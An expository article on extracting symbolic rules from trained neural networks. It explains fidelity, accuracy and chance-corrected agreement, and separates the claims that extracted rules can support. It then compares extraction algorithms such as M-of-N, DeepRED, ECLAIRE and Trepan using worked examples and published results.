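# Testing rules extracted from neural networks against random-data controls

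## What is an extracted rule, and what can it be claimed to show?

Rule extraction produces symbolic rules that describe what a trained neural network computes. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, often thousands of them, and nobody can work out a decision just by looking at them. A rule such as "if the first two symptoms are present, or the third is absent, diagnose the disease" expresses the same decision, or nearly the same one, in a form a doctor can check. The field dates from the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems on simple networks and wrote a routine for extracting rules from them. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a surge of methods in the 1990s, then a decline, then renewed interest recently.

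An extraction algorithm usually returns rules for any network it is given, even one that learned nothing. Readable rules alone therefore show little, and one has to know what they are supposed to be evidence of before testing them.

### A network with three inputs

A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. Signals travel only forward, from the input layer through any hidden layers to the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to the labels in the training data.

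In a small example, three inputs A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, feed a single output unit with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5. The unit outputs 1 when A + B − 2C + 0.5 is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
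| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The inputs and the output column together form a truth table, and a mapping from 0/1 inputs to a 0/1 output is a Boolean function. Three inputs give eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. To turn the table into rules, we write each row with output 1 as an AND-term (the first row becomes "not A and not B and not C") and join the five terms with OR. A formula that is an OR of AND-terms is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The five terms simplify to "(A and B) or (not C)".

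Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a similar example and asks two things of each rule. It must be valid, meaning its conditions guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. "Not C" is valid because the sum is at least 0.5 whenever C is 0, and "A and B" is valid because the sum is then at least 1 + 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5. A rule should also be as general as possible. We can't drop B from "A and B", because the rule would then be wrong for the row A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, where the sum is −0.5.

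Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) claims that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and contrasts it with networks designed so that a formula can be read directly from them. That claim is too strong for 0/1 inputs, since an exact table always exists. But a table for thirty such inputs needs more than a billion rows, so practical algorithms produce short rules that agree with the network most of the time. Continuous inputs also need thresholds, such as "age above 60", before they can appear in a Boolean rule. Craven's definition of the task allows for approximation, since the description should be "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

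### Why people extract rules

One reason to extract rules is to check a model before relying on it. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, lists process control, aircraft-icing forecasts and medical diagnosis among the uses where a network's reliability needs validation, and says experts can use extracted rules to check it. A related reason is auditing. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, use a genetic algorithm to evolve rules that copy networks trained on breast-cancer, heart-disease and diabetes data, arguing that clinicians must be able to verify the steps behind a prediction. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give a legal reason, the European "right to an explanation".

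Extracted rules have a different use in scientific discovery. A network may have learned a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and rules would reveal it. For example, Weigend and colleagues trained a network to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and shared it with Craven because they wanted to understand what it had learned.

An auditor who wants to know about the network, including its mistakes, needs different measurements from a scientist who is using the network to learn about currencies or tumours.

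### Fidelity and accuracy

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the usual formulas. Let x be drawn from a set X of test inputs, and let h(x) be the correct label, N(x) the network's output and R(x) the output of the rules. Then:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy of the rules = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

accuracy of the network = 1 − Pr[N(x) ≠ h(x)]

Not everyone uses these terms this way. Kodavanti and colleagues' "accuracy objective" measures fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules reproduce the network's output.

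The accuracies of the rules and the network can differ by at most 1 − fidelity. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the inputs where they disagree, which make up a share of 1 − fidelity. The difference reaches this limit only if the same one is right every time they disagree.

Craven's results show that this limit is usually loose. His algorithm, Trepan, queries a network and builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that converts directly into rules. The table gives test-set percentages for seven tasks. The last two columns of figures are calculated by subtraction.

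| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Actual gap | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 83.9 | 91.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Telephone-line faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 89.3 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
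| Dollar–mark rate, up or down | 61.6 | 60.6 | about 80 | 1.0 | about 20 |

The exchange-rate network and its tree differ in accuracy by one percentage point, yet they give opposite forecasts on about one day in five. Because there are only two possible forecasts, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network alone is right on about 10.5% of all days and the tree alone on about 9.5%, so their overall accuracies are nearly equal. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tree is a close copy of the network.

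An extracted rule with high fidelity must be about as accurate as the network, but the converse does not hold. The two accuracies guarantee only a fidelity of at least their sum minus one, because both models must be right on at least that share of inputs. For the exchange-rate pair, this minimum is 22%. It is informative only when both accuracies are high. For example, two models that are each 98% accurate must agree on at least 96% of inputs. Trieu and Son aim for a logic program that ideally corresponds one-to-one to the network's input-output pairs, and they report that the extracted program stays highly accurate on two synthetic datasets. That result supports the correspondence only up to the minimum fidelity that the two models' accuracies guarantee.

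### Agreement by chance

Rules can reach a fidelity of 82% by chance. Suppose a disease is rare and the network outputs "no" on 90% of inputs. Suppose the rules also output "no" on 90% of inputs, but on inputs selected independently of the network. Both then output "no" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and "yes" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%, even though the rules contain no information about which patients the network singles out. A single rule that always outputs "no" would agree with the network on 90%.

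Cohen's kappa is the standard correction for chance agreement. *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) defines it as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected at random. In the example, a fidelity of 91% gives κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, while the rule "always no" gives κ = 0.

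Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judged whether a language model's stated reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 82.3% of one group of 3,232 cases, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another group of 2,829 cases, with a higher kappa of 0.42. However, *Whose Safety?* (2026) warns that kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, even if disagreements are rare. If rules and network each output "no" 99% of the time and disagree on one input in a hundred, kappa is only about 0.49. Reporting the raw fidelity, the share of each answer, and kappa together is safest.

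### Which inputs?

Every formula above contains the set X, and a different X can give a different fidelity for the same rules and the same network. Suppose an algorithm applied to the earlier three-input network finds only the rule "not C" and misses "A and B". The rule and the network disagree on a single row, A = B = C = 1. Fidelity is 87.5% if all eight rows are equally common, 100% if A and B never occur together, and 50% if half of all cases fall on that row.

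Craven measures fidelity on real examples held back from the extraction, so that the estimate is unbiased and each kind of input counts as often as it actually occurs. This is a sensible default, but it gives little information about inputs that are rare now but later become common. When the original data are lost, Kodavanti and colleagues draw each feature at random from within its original range and record the network's outputs, so the rules must cover combinations the training data may hardly contain. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that the choice of inputs should depend on what one wants to know about the network, and that the choice is harder for a system that acts in an environment, because the rules, once in control, would lead it into situations that the network never meets.

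Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how closely simplified stand-ins for a network match it on familiar and new data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to match brackets of 20 kinds nested up to ten deep, then built the stand-ins by reducing some of the internal vectors to fewer dimensions. These stand-ins are not extracted rules, but they serve the same purpose. With as few as four dimensions, the stand-in made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the full network on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the full network still got almost everything right, but the stand-in deviated considerably. A different simplification erred the other way, slightly outperforming the network on deeper nesting and so making the network look better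 than it was.

Average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity in part of the data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that the fidelity of explanation models differs significantly between subgroups of the data. The gaps were generally largest in a dataset that distinguishes five racial groups.

### Zhou's dilemma and the older criteria

In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility as criteria for extracted rules. Researchers mostly tried to score well on all four. Zhou objected that the first two conflict. When the network mislabels a test input, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct label lose fidelity. He had met this problem with an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another, and he had no principle for choosing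 between them.

He answers by separating two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks is meant to produce an accurate and readable model. The network is only a means to that end, so fidelity to it is irrelevant. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to help us understand the network itself, which makes accuracy irrelevant.

As derived earlier, rules can be more accurate than their network by at most 1 − fidelity, and never by more than the network's error rate. If the network is 98% accurate, the rules can gain at most two percentage points. The exchange-rate network is wrong on 38% of days, so rules extracted from it could forecast well while describing the network poorly.

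Kodavanti and colleagues found that their rules were sometimes more accurate than the network they had been evolved to copy, particularly on patients with extreme values, and they suggest that the rules capture general principles. The extra accuracy is welcome if the rules will replace the network, but it is a problem for an audit. It can come only from inputs where the network errs and the rules do not, and those are the inputs an auditor is looking for. Bewley calls such a result "actively bad" when the network stays in use.

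The other two criteria, consistency and comprehensibility, attract less argument. In Zhou's summary, consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. (*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the word differently, calling a set of rules consistent if at least one network could satisfy all of them.) Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Both are worth having, but a trivial rule set can satisfy them. "Always no" is as short as a rule set can be, and it comes out the same after every training session if "no" is always the most common answer. Consistency also doesn't show that training affected the rules, even though testing it involves retraining the network. The retraining uses data with the same pattern, so an artifact of the extraction algorithm or the architecture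 will recur as reliably as a real finding.

### Four claims about a set of rules

Someone who presents extracted rules may be making any of four claims. The *match claim* is that the rules agree with the network. The *learning claim* is that they result from training. The *data claim* is that they hold in new data. The *mechanism claim* is that they describe the network's internal computation. Each claim can be true while the next is false, as the three-input network shows.

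Suppose the network was never trained and its weights of 1, 1 and −2 came from a random number generator. The formula (A and B) or (not C) still agrees with the network on all eight rows. The match claim therefore holds, but the learning claim fails because the rules did not result from training.

Next, suppose that coin tosses label each of the eight input combinations, and a larger network is trained until it reproduces all eight labels, so that it has memorised noise. Rules obtained by writing out its truth table as a DNF describe the network with 100% fidelity. They also result from training, because other tosses would have led to other rules. But if new tosses label a fresh set of cases, the rules will be right half the time on average. The match and learning claims therefore hold, but the data claim fails. A reader may not be able to tell this from the formula, because one of the 256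 possible labellings produces exactly (A and B) or (not C), and many of the others simplify to something equally neat.

Suppose the rule is true of the world, so that patients have the disease when A and B are present or C is absent, and two networks are trained on their records. One has two hidden units, the first active when A and B are both 1 and the second active when C is 0, and an output unit that fires if either is active. The other is the single unit from the start of this section. Both give the right answer for every patient, and the same DNF fits both. In the first network, each term of the DNF corresponds to a hidden unit. The second network computes a single weighted sum, in which C has twice the weight of A or B and the opposite sign, so no part of it computes "A and B". The match, learning and data claims hold for both networks, but the mechanism claim fails for the second.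 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, treats this as an open problem for readable stand-ins in general, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms.

However, the claims do not build on one another. In some cases of Zhou's dilemma, the data claim holds up better than the match claim. The exchange-rate tree is nearly such a case, because it forecasts about as well as the network but matches it only moderately well.

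To test the match claim, it is enough to run the rules and the network on the same well-chosen inputs and count how often they agree. This cannot settle the learning claim, because fidelity is calculated only from the rules R and the network N, not from the training data, the labels or the starting weights. Rules extracted from a trained network and from a random one can therefore both score 100%. If rules result from training, the same extraction procedure would have returned something different without it, and testing this requires running the procedure without that training. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests a simple version of this test for interpretability research in general, which is to compare a trained model with its own random initialisation.

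The data claim also needs a comparison, even when accuracy is measured on fresh examples. The exchange-rate tree's 60.6% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing that forecasting a repeat of the previous day's movement scored 52.8%. Over 216 test days, that difference had a p-value of 0.10: if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Craven had also extracted several trees with different settings and kept the one that best matched the network on a separate validation set. This is good practice, but each such choice gives a good result another chance to arise by luck. The two accuracies don't show how often the whole process of training, extraction and selection would yield rules this good from data with no pattern. To find out, one has to remove the pattern, for instance by shuffling the labels, and run the whole process again.

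## How do algorithms turn a trained network into rules?

Extraction algorithms for feedforward networks fall into two main groups. A *decompositional method* uses the network's weights or internal activations (the numbers its units output), describes the units with rules, and combines these into rules about the inputs. A *pedagogical method* uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs, so it would work on any other classifier. Both must simplify, which can create an *artefact*, a pattern in the rules that comes from the extraction method, the architecture or the search rather than from learning.

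### One unit by hand

Suppose a unit has three 0/1 inputs, A, B and C, and fires (outputs 1) when 2A + 2B + C is at least 3. No single input reaches 3, but any two do, since A and B together give 4 and either of them with C gives 3. The unit therefore fires when at least two of the inputs are 1. In DNF this rule is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", which can be shortened to "2 of {A, B, C}".

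This rule agrees with the unit on all eight input combinations. But it treats the three inputs alike, so it doesn't show that C has half the weight of A. Even a unit with weights 100, 99 and 2 and a threshold of 101 has the same rule, because it also fires when any two inputs are present.

The lost information matters if the inputs come from an earlier layer, where they can take values between 0 and 1. With A = B = 0.75 and C = 0, the first unit's sum is 3 and it fires. With A = C = 0.75 and B = 0, the sum is only 2.25, so the unit does not fire. The symmetric rule treats these two cases alike.

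### Rounding a unit to a Boolean function

Most trained networks use units whose output changes smoothly. A common choice is the sigmoid, S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the sum z grows. Tsukimoto (2000), in *Extracting rules from trained neural networks*, approximates such units by Boolean functions. To find the nearest Boolean function, we round the unit's output in each row of its truth table to 0 or 1. This minimises the total squared difference because each row contributes separately.

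The table does this for the worked unit in sigmoid form, with z = 2A + 2B + C − 2.5.

| Inputs present | z | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| All three | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1 |

The result is again "2 of {A, B, C}". But rounding produces a Boolean function whatever the weights are, because any column of zeros and ones in a truth table defines such a function. For example, the arbitrary weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 with a bias of −0.1 give "A or (C and not B)", which looks like something a network might have learned. This unit outputs 0.475 with no inputs present and 0.525 with C alone, and rounding turns these similar values into 0 and 1.

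Rounding errors can also add up from layer to layer. Suppose a second unit adds the outputs of three units like the one in the table and fires if the total exceeds 1. When only A is present, the total is about 1.13, so the second unit fires. In the rules, each of the three outputs is rounded to 0, so the total is 0 and the second unit doesn't fire.

A full truth table doubles in size with each extra input, so Tsukimoto gives a faster algorithm that builds up short terms. One can check a short term without the table by assuming the worst-case value for every input it leaves out. For "A and C" in the worked unit, the worst case is B = 0, and the sum still reaches 3. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) point out in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* that the user of Tsukimoto's algorithm has to set a maximum term length. The algorithm may miss the function if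 this maximum is too small, and may take too long to run if it is large.

### Exact rules for threshold units

Liu and colleagues' own method is exact for a single threshold unit, which outputs only 0 or 1. It first removes negative weights by replacing each negatively weighted input with its negation, then sorts the weights from largest to smallest. The first section's network, whose sum is A + B − 2C + 0.5, becomes 2(not C) + A + B ≥ 1.5.

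The algorithm then tests the largest weight. If this weight reaches the threshold alone, its input is sufficient, and the algorithm joins it to the rest of the rule with OR. If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the input is necessary, and the algorithm joins it with AND and lowers the threshold by its weight. It then repeats the test on the remaining inputs. In the example, "not C" has a weight of 2, which exceeds 1.5, so the rule begins "not C or …". Neither A nor B reaches 1.5 alone, so both are necessary. The result is "not C or (A and B)", the formula found earlier from the truth table.

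This procedure fails on 2A + 2B + C ≥ 3, because A is neither sufficient nor necessary. The algorithm then tests for an "at least k of n" rule by checking whether the k smallest weights sum to at least the threshold and the k − 1 largest do not. For k = 2, the two smallest weights sum to 3 and the largest is 2, so the algorithm returns "2 of {A, B, C}". If this test also fails, the algorithm sets the largest-weight input to 1 and then to 0, and starts again on each case.

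The length of the output depends on the algorithm as well as the function, so a long rule doesn't show that a unit computes something complicated. For a five-input unit that fires when any two inputs are present, Liu and colleagues' method gives one "2 of 5" rule and Tsukimoto's gives ten AND-terms. But Liu and colleagues' method can also give a long rule for a simple function. In one of their examples, a unit has six large weights and a seventh too small to matter. The unit is equivalent to "at least three of the first six", yet the method outputs a nested formula in which inputs appear 34 times.

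In their experiments, Liu and colleagues applied the method to sigmoid networks with hidden layers, dropped the "k of n" test, and kept only terms with at most three conditions. They illustrate the three-condition limit with a unit that fires when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + 2x₅ is at least 10. Their shortened rule is right on 31 of the 32 input combinations, but it wrongly makes x₁ necessary. The unit also fires without x₁ when the other four inputs are all present, because their weights sum to 10.

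They trained three architectures on each of three datasets. One dataset was synthetic, with 16,384 samples labelled by a known rule from cell biology that used five variables, plus ten variables of pure noise. The algorithm returned the correct rule from all three networks trained on this dataset. This *planted-rule test* shows that the procedure can recover a rule of this kind when one exists, but it doesn't show what the procedure returns when the data contain no rule.

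On the 1984 voting records of 232 members of the US Congress, all three networks gave the same rule, which Tsukimoto had also found. It classifies a member as a Democrat if they voted against freezing physicians' fees, or if they cast three particular votes on the budget, anti-satellite weapons and synthetic fuels, and it is 98.3% accurate. On 5,644 mushrooms, the rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spore print isn't green. This rule is 99.7% accurate, compared with 94.5% for Tsukimoto's rule on the same mushrooms. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees directly from data, found the odour condition without a network and reached 98.7%, so most of the rule's accuracy is available from the data alone.

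Liu and colleagues report accuracy on the training records but not fidelity. We can still calculate a minimum fidelity, because they stopped training when the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.02. A misclassified record has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so if 0.02 is the average per record, the networks misclassified fewer than 2.9% of records. The bound in the first section then puts fidelity on those records above 95% for the voting data and 96% for the mushroom data.

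The point at which training stops can change the rules drastically. In another mushroom experiment, Liu and colleagues extracted the same short rule at mean squared errors of 0.0228 and 0.00258, but a rule with more than 20 literals (inputs or their negations) at 0.00086. A misclassified record adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so the last two networks were wrong on at most about 1.0% and 0.3% of records. They must therefore have agreed on more than 98% of mushrooms, yet only one produced a readable rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the long rule to overfitting and advise choosing the stopping point carefully. Their advice is reasonable, but it means that the researcher's choice of when to stop partly determines whether the rules look neat.

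### Grouping similar weights: M-of-N

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses the pattern in the worked example, where several inputs can stand in for one another. Towell and Shavlik start with an expert's rules, build a network whose initial weights encode them, and train it on examples. They then extract rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". They assume that units are almost fully on or off and that training has not changed what each unit represents.

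Their algorithm has six steps.

1. *Cluster* the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest clusters until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. *Average* the weights within each cluster.
3. *Eliminate* clusters that cannot affect whether the unit fires, and clusters that never matter for the training examples.
4. *Refit* the biases by further training, with the weights held fixed.
5. *Extract* one weighted rule from each unit.
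6. *Simplify* the weighted rules into M-of-N form where this takes five rules or fewer.

In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has three links with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. One strong link and all four weak ones total 10.5, which is below the unit's threshold, while two strong links total 12.2, which is above it. The weak links therefore never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold, so the algorithm deletes them and returns a "2 of 3" rule.

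Averaging is riskier. Suppose a unit has weights of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B and a threshold of 0.85. It fires for A alone but not for B alone. Because the weights are only 0.2 apart, the algorithm sets both to 0.9. Either input is now enough to fire the unit, so the rule "A" becomes "A or B". Refitting the bias can't fix this, because inputs with equal weights are interchangeable at any threshold.

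Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. One was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene, in 106 sequences. The other was to find splice junctions, where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA, in 1,000 sequences. For comparison, they wrote SUBSET, which searches for every set of links that guarantees a unit will fire, up to a limit on the number of rules.

| Task and method | Fidelity on training examples | Agreement where the network is wrong | Rules |
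|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 10% | 9 in the printed example |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 24% | 322 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 31% | fewer than the expert's 21 |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 38% | 364 |

On promoters, the accuracy of the M-of-N rules on unseen examples did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. However, the rules can hide a network's errors from auditors. On promoters, they disagreed with the network on 90% of its training errors, and because that task has only two classes, they gave the correct answer in those cases.

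Towell and Shavlik argue that the rules are accurate because extraction prunes away the network's overfitting. In support, they found that training the promoter networks with a method that overfits less made the networks more accurate but had little effect on the rules, which lost the advantage they had shown in earlier tests. This explanation is plausible, but it means that steps 3 and 4 produce a somewhat different classifier from the one under study.

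The extracted promoter rules ignored the expert's conditions about the shape of the DNA. Towell and Shavlik argued that their method, M-of-N, had not caused this, because another algorithm that revises rules without a network dropped the same conditions. This is good evidence against a quirk of M-of-N, but both algorithms used the same 106 sequences, so a quirk of those sequences could still be the cause.

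Towell and Shavlik also ran planted-rule tests on the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible cases and known rules. They damaged the rules in various ways, then built and trained networks from the damaged versions. M-of-N recovered the exact rules in four of five versions of the first problem, and in every version of the second that it learned. However, these networks began with a damaged copy of the answer, so parts of a recovered rule may have been there before training. The promoter networks are more convincing evidence that the rules came from training, because the expert's original rules recognised no promoters.

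### Trees through the layers: DeepRED and ECLAIRE

*DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extends an older method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. DeepRED feeds the training inputs through the network and records every unit's activation. It then uses C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. A branch of this tree might read "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, answer class 1".

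Next, for every condition in the tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", DeepRED grows a new tree that predicts it from the layer before. It repeats this down to the inputs, then substitutes the rules for each layer into those for the next and deletes contradictions and redundant conditions. The substitution takes a lot of computation because the number of rules multiplies with each layer. For example, if a rule has three conditions and the layer below has four rules for each, it expands into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

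Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, which were trained on handwritten digits, letters, two artificial datasets and an eight-input XOR function, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. They varied the tree settings, the amount of data and the degree of input pruning, which discards inputs the network doesn't need. About 46% of the runs exceeded the limit on memory (10,000 megabytes) or time (24 hours). DeepRED's best rules beat those of a pedagogical baseline, which ran C4.5 on the network's outputs, on one artificial dataset, but the baseline's rules were shorter and more faithful to the network on the other. More data often made DeepRED's rules less faithful, which Zilke and colleagues could not explain.

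The most striking result is for XOR, where no single input indicates whether the total is odd. An ordinary tree learner therefore has no useful first split, and the baseline never did better than guessing. The hidden units had already combined inputs in pairs, and DeepRED could learn these simple combinations one at a time. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it produced rules with 100% fidelity. The rules contained 1,024 conditions, the minimum for XOR in this form, because each of the 128 positive cases needs all eight inputs.

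This network's weights were set by hand, not learned from data, and the extraction worked perfectly. The extracted rules therefore satisfy the match claim even though the learning claim is false.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, an algorithm that keeps the rules from multiplying. ECLAIRE learns a rule set for each hidden layer that predicts the network's answer directly from that layer. For each rule, it marks which training inputs satisfy the whole "if" part, then learns rules that predict those marks from the original inputs. A rule with three conditions therefore needs one such step instead of three sets of substitutes. ECLAIRE then pools the resulting rules from all layers and predicts by majority vote.

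The table compares ECLAIRE with a pedagogical baseline that runs C5.0, a successor to C4.5, on the network's predictions. All figures are averages over five data splits, and all except the rule counts are percentages.

| Task | Network accuracy | ECLAIRE accuracy | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | Baseline fidelity | Baseline rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features, with eight irrelevant ones | 96.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 87 | 53.0 | 1 (empty) |
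| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 97.9 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 48 | 93.0 | 22 |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 91.2 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 30 | 89.3 | 13 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 86.3 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 396 | 85.4 | 58 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 97.9 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 1,485 | 94.1 | 151 |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 95.0 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 1,219 | 60.3 | 468 |

The MiniBooNE figures cannot all be right, because the two accuracies differ by 6.5 points and a fidelity of 94.6% allows a difference of at most 5.4 points. The network accuracy of 97.9 ± 0.3% is the same as for the first breast-cancer task, so it may be a copying error.

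In the histological task, one class makes up 91.3% of the cases, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than either the ECLAIRE rules or the network. The network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) is 88.4% and ECLAIRE's is 77.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both therefore distinguish the classes better than chance, but the accuracy and fidelity figures don't show this.

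Outside XOR, reading the hidden layers improves fidelity over the baseline by at most two percentage points and produces two to ten times as many rules. On the letters, fidelity is almost five points lower than the baseline. The evidence supports decompositional methods mainly for functions like XOR, where trees grown directly from the inputs fail.

The XOR task also provides direct evidence of an artefact. Only the first two of its ten features affect the label, and ECLAIRE's rules rarely include the other eight. An improved DeepRED and a related method, REM-D, extracted rules from the same kind of network with about 88% fidelity, but a large share of those rules depended on irrelevant features. Both methods also needed thousands of rules on average, and the number varied enormously between splits. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame the substitution step, because decision trees are sensitive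 to small changes in their data and the method multiplies their outputs. Someone who had only the DeepRED rules might conclude that the network relied on features it hardly used.

### Rules about activation patterns

Layer-by-layer trees become unmanageable in modern image classifiers, so *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a summary of which units are active. Its method, NeuroLogic, counts a unit as active for a class if the unit outputs more than zero on at least a set share of that class's examples, such as 95%. It counts a unit as inactive if the unit outputs zero on at least that share, and otherwise leaves the unit's state undetermined.

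NeuroLogic uses this pattern to pick out units tied to a class, then finds the units in the previous layer that contribute most to them. It chooses a threshold for each of these earlier units, so that a statement like "unit 7 is above its threshold" is either true or false, and learns logical rules that predict the class from these statements.

The last stage translates the statements into terms people understand. In a small network, each statement corresponds to linear constraints on the inputs, and an optimisation program can convert these into ranges such as "feature 1 is between 0.6 and 1". For ResNet, a deep image classifier, the method searches for image regions whose removal makes a statement false, and a person then names what the regions show. One resulting rule identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears.

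The choice of layer, the 95% share, the thresholds and the person who names the regions can all affect such a rule. Geng and colleagues' search tests whether a region matters to a unit, but a person looks at a collection of regions and decides to call them "ears". Another person might choose a broader or narrower word, and the rule's logic would look the same.

### Using only the network's answers: Trepan

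Trepan, which produced the exchange-rate tree in the first section, is the best-known pedagogical method. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the network as an oracle that can label any number of inputs. An ordinary tree learner has few training examples left near the bottom of the tree, so Trepan generates new inputs there and uses the network to label them.

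To generate an input, Trepan draws each feature separately, using its frequency in the training data, and makes sure that the result satisfies the tests on the path to the current node. It considers at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, before choosing each split. It always expands the node with the largest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n. This puts the effort where the tree disagrees with the network most often.

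Trepan compares possible splits by their gain ratio. Let H be the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. Then

gain ratio = (H(class) − H(class | split)) / H(split).

Trepan's search recovers the worked unit's rule without using its weights. The unit fires on four of eight equally common inputs, so H(class) is 1. Splitting on A, B or C alone gives a gain ratio of 0.19. Starting from A, Trepan may add a condition and either keep the number of conditions that must hold the same or raise it by one. Adding B gives "1 of {A, B}" or "2 of {A, B}", which both score 0.38. Adding C to the second gives "2 of {A, B, C}", which separates the classes perfectly and scores 1.

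Trepan makes a node a leaf when it estimates, within a permitted chance of error, that nearly all inputs reaching the node belong to one class. The published experiments set "nearly all" at 95% and the permitted chance of error at 5%. Growth also stops when the tree has 15 internal nodes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 nodes | Trepan nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
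| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was significant on all but the promoters task. A third algorithm, which used M-of-N splits but no network, also did worse than Trepan, so the form of the splits cannot explain the advantage. Trepan must have got something from the network's answers that the other two algorithms did not get from the data alone.

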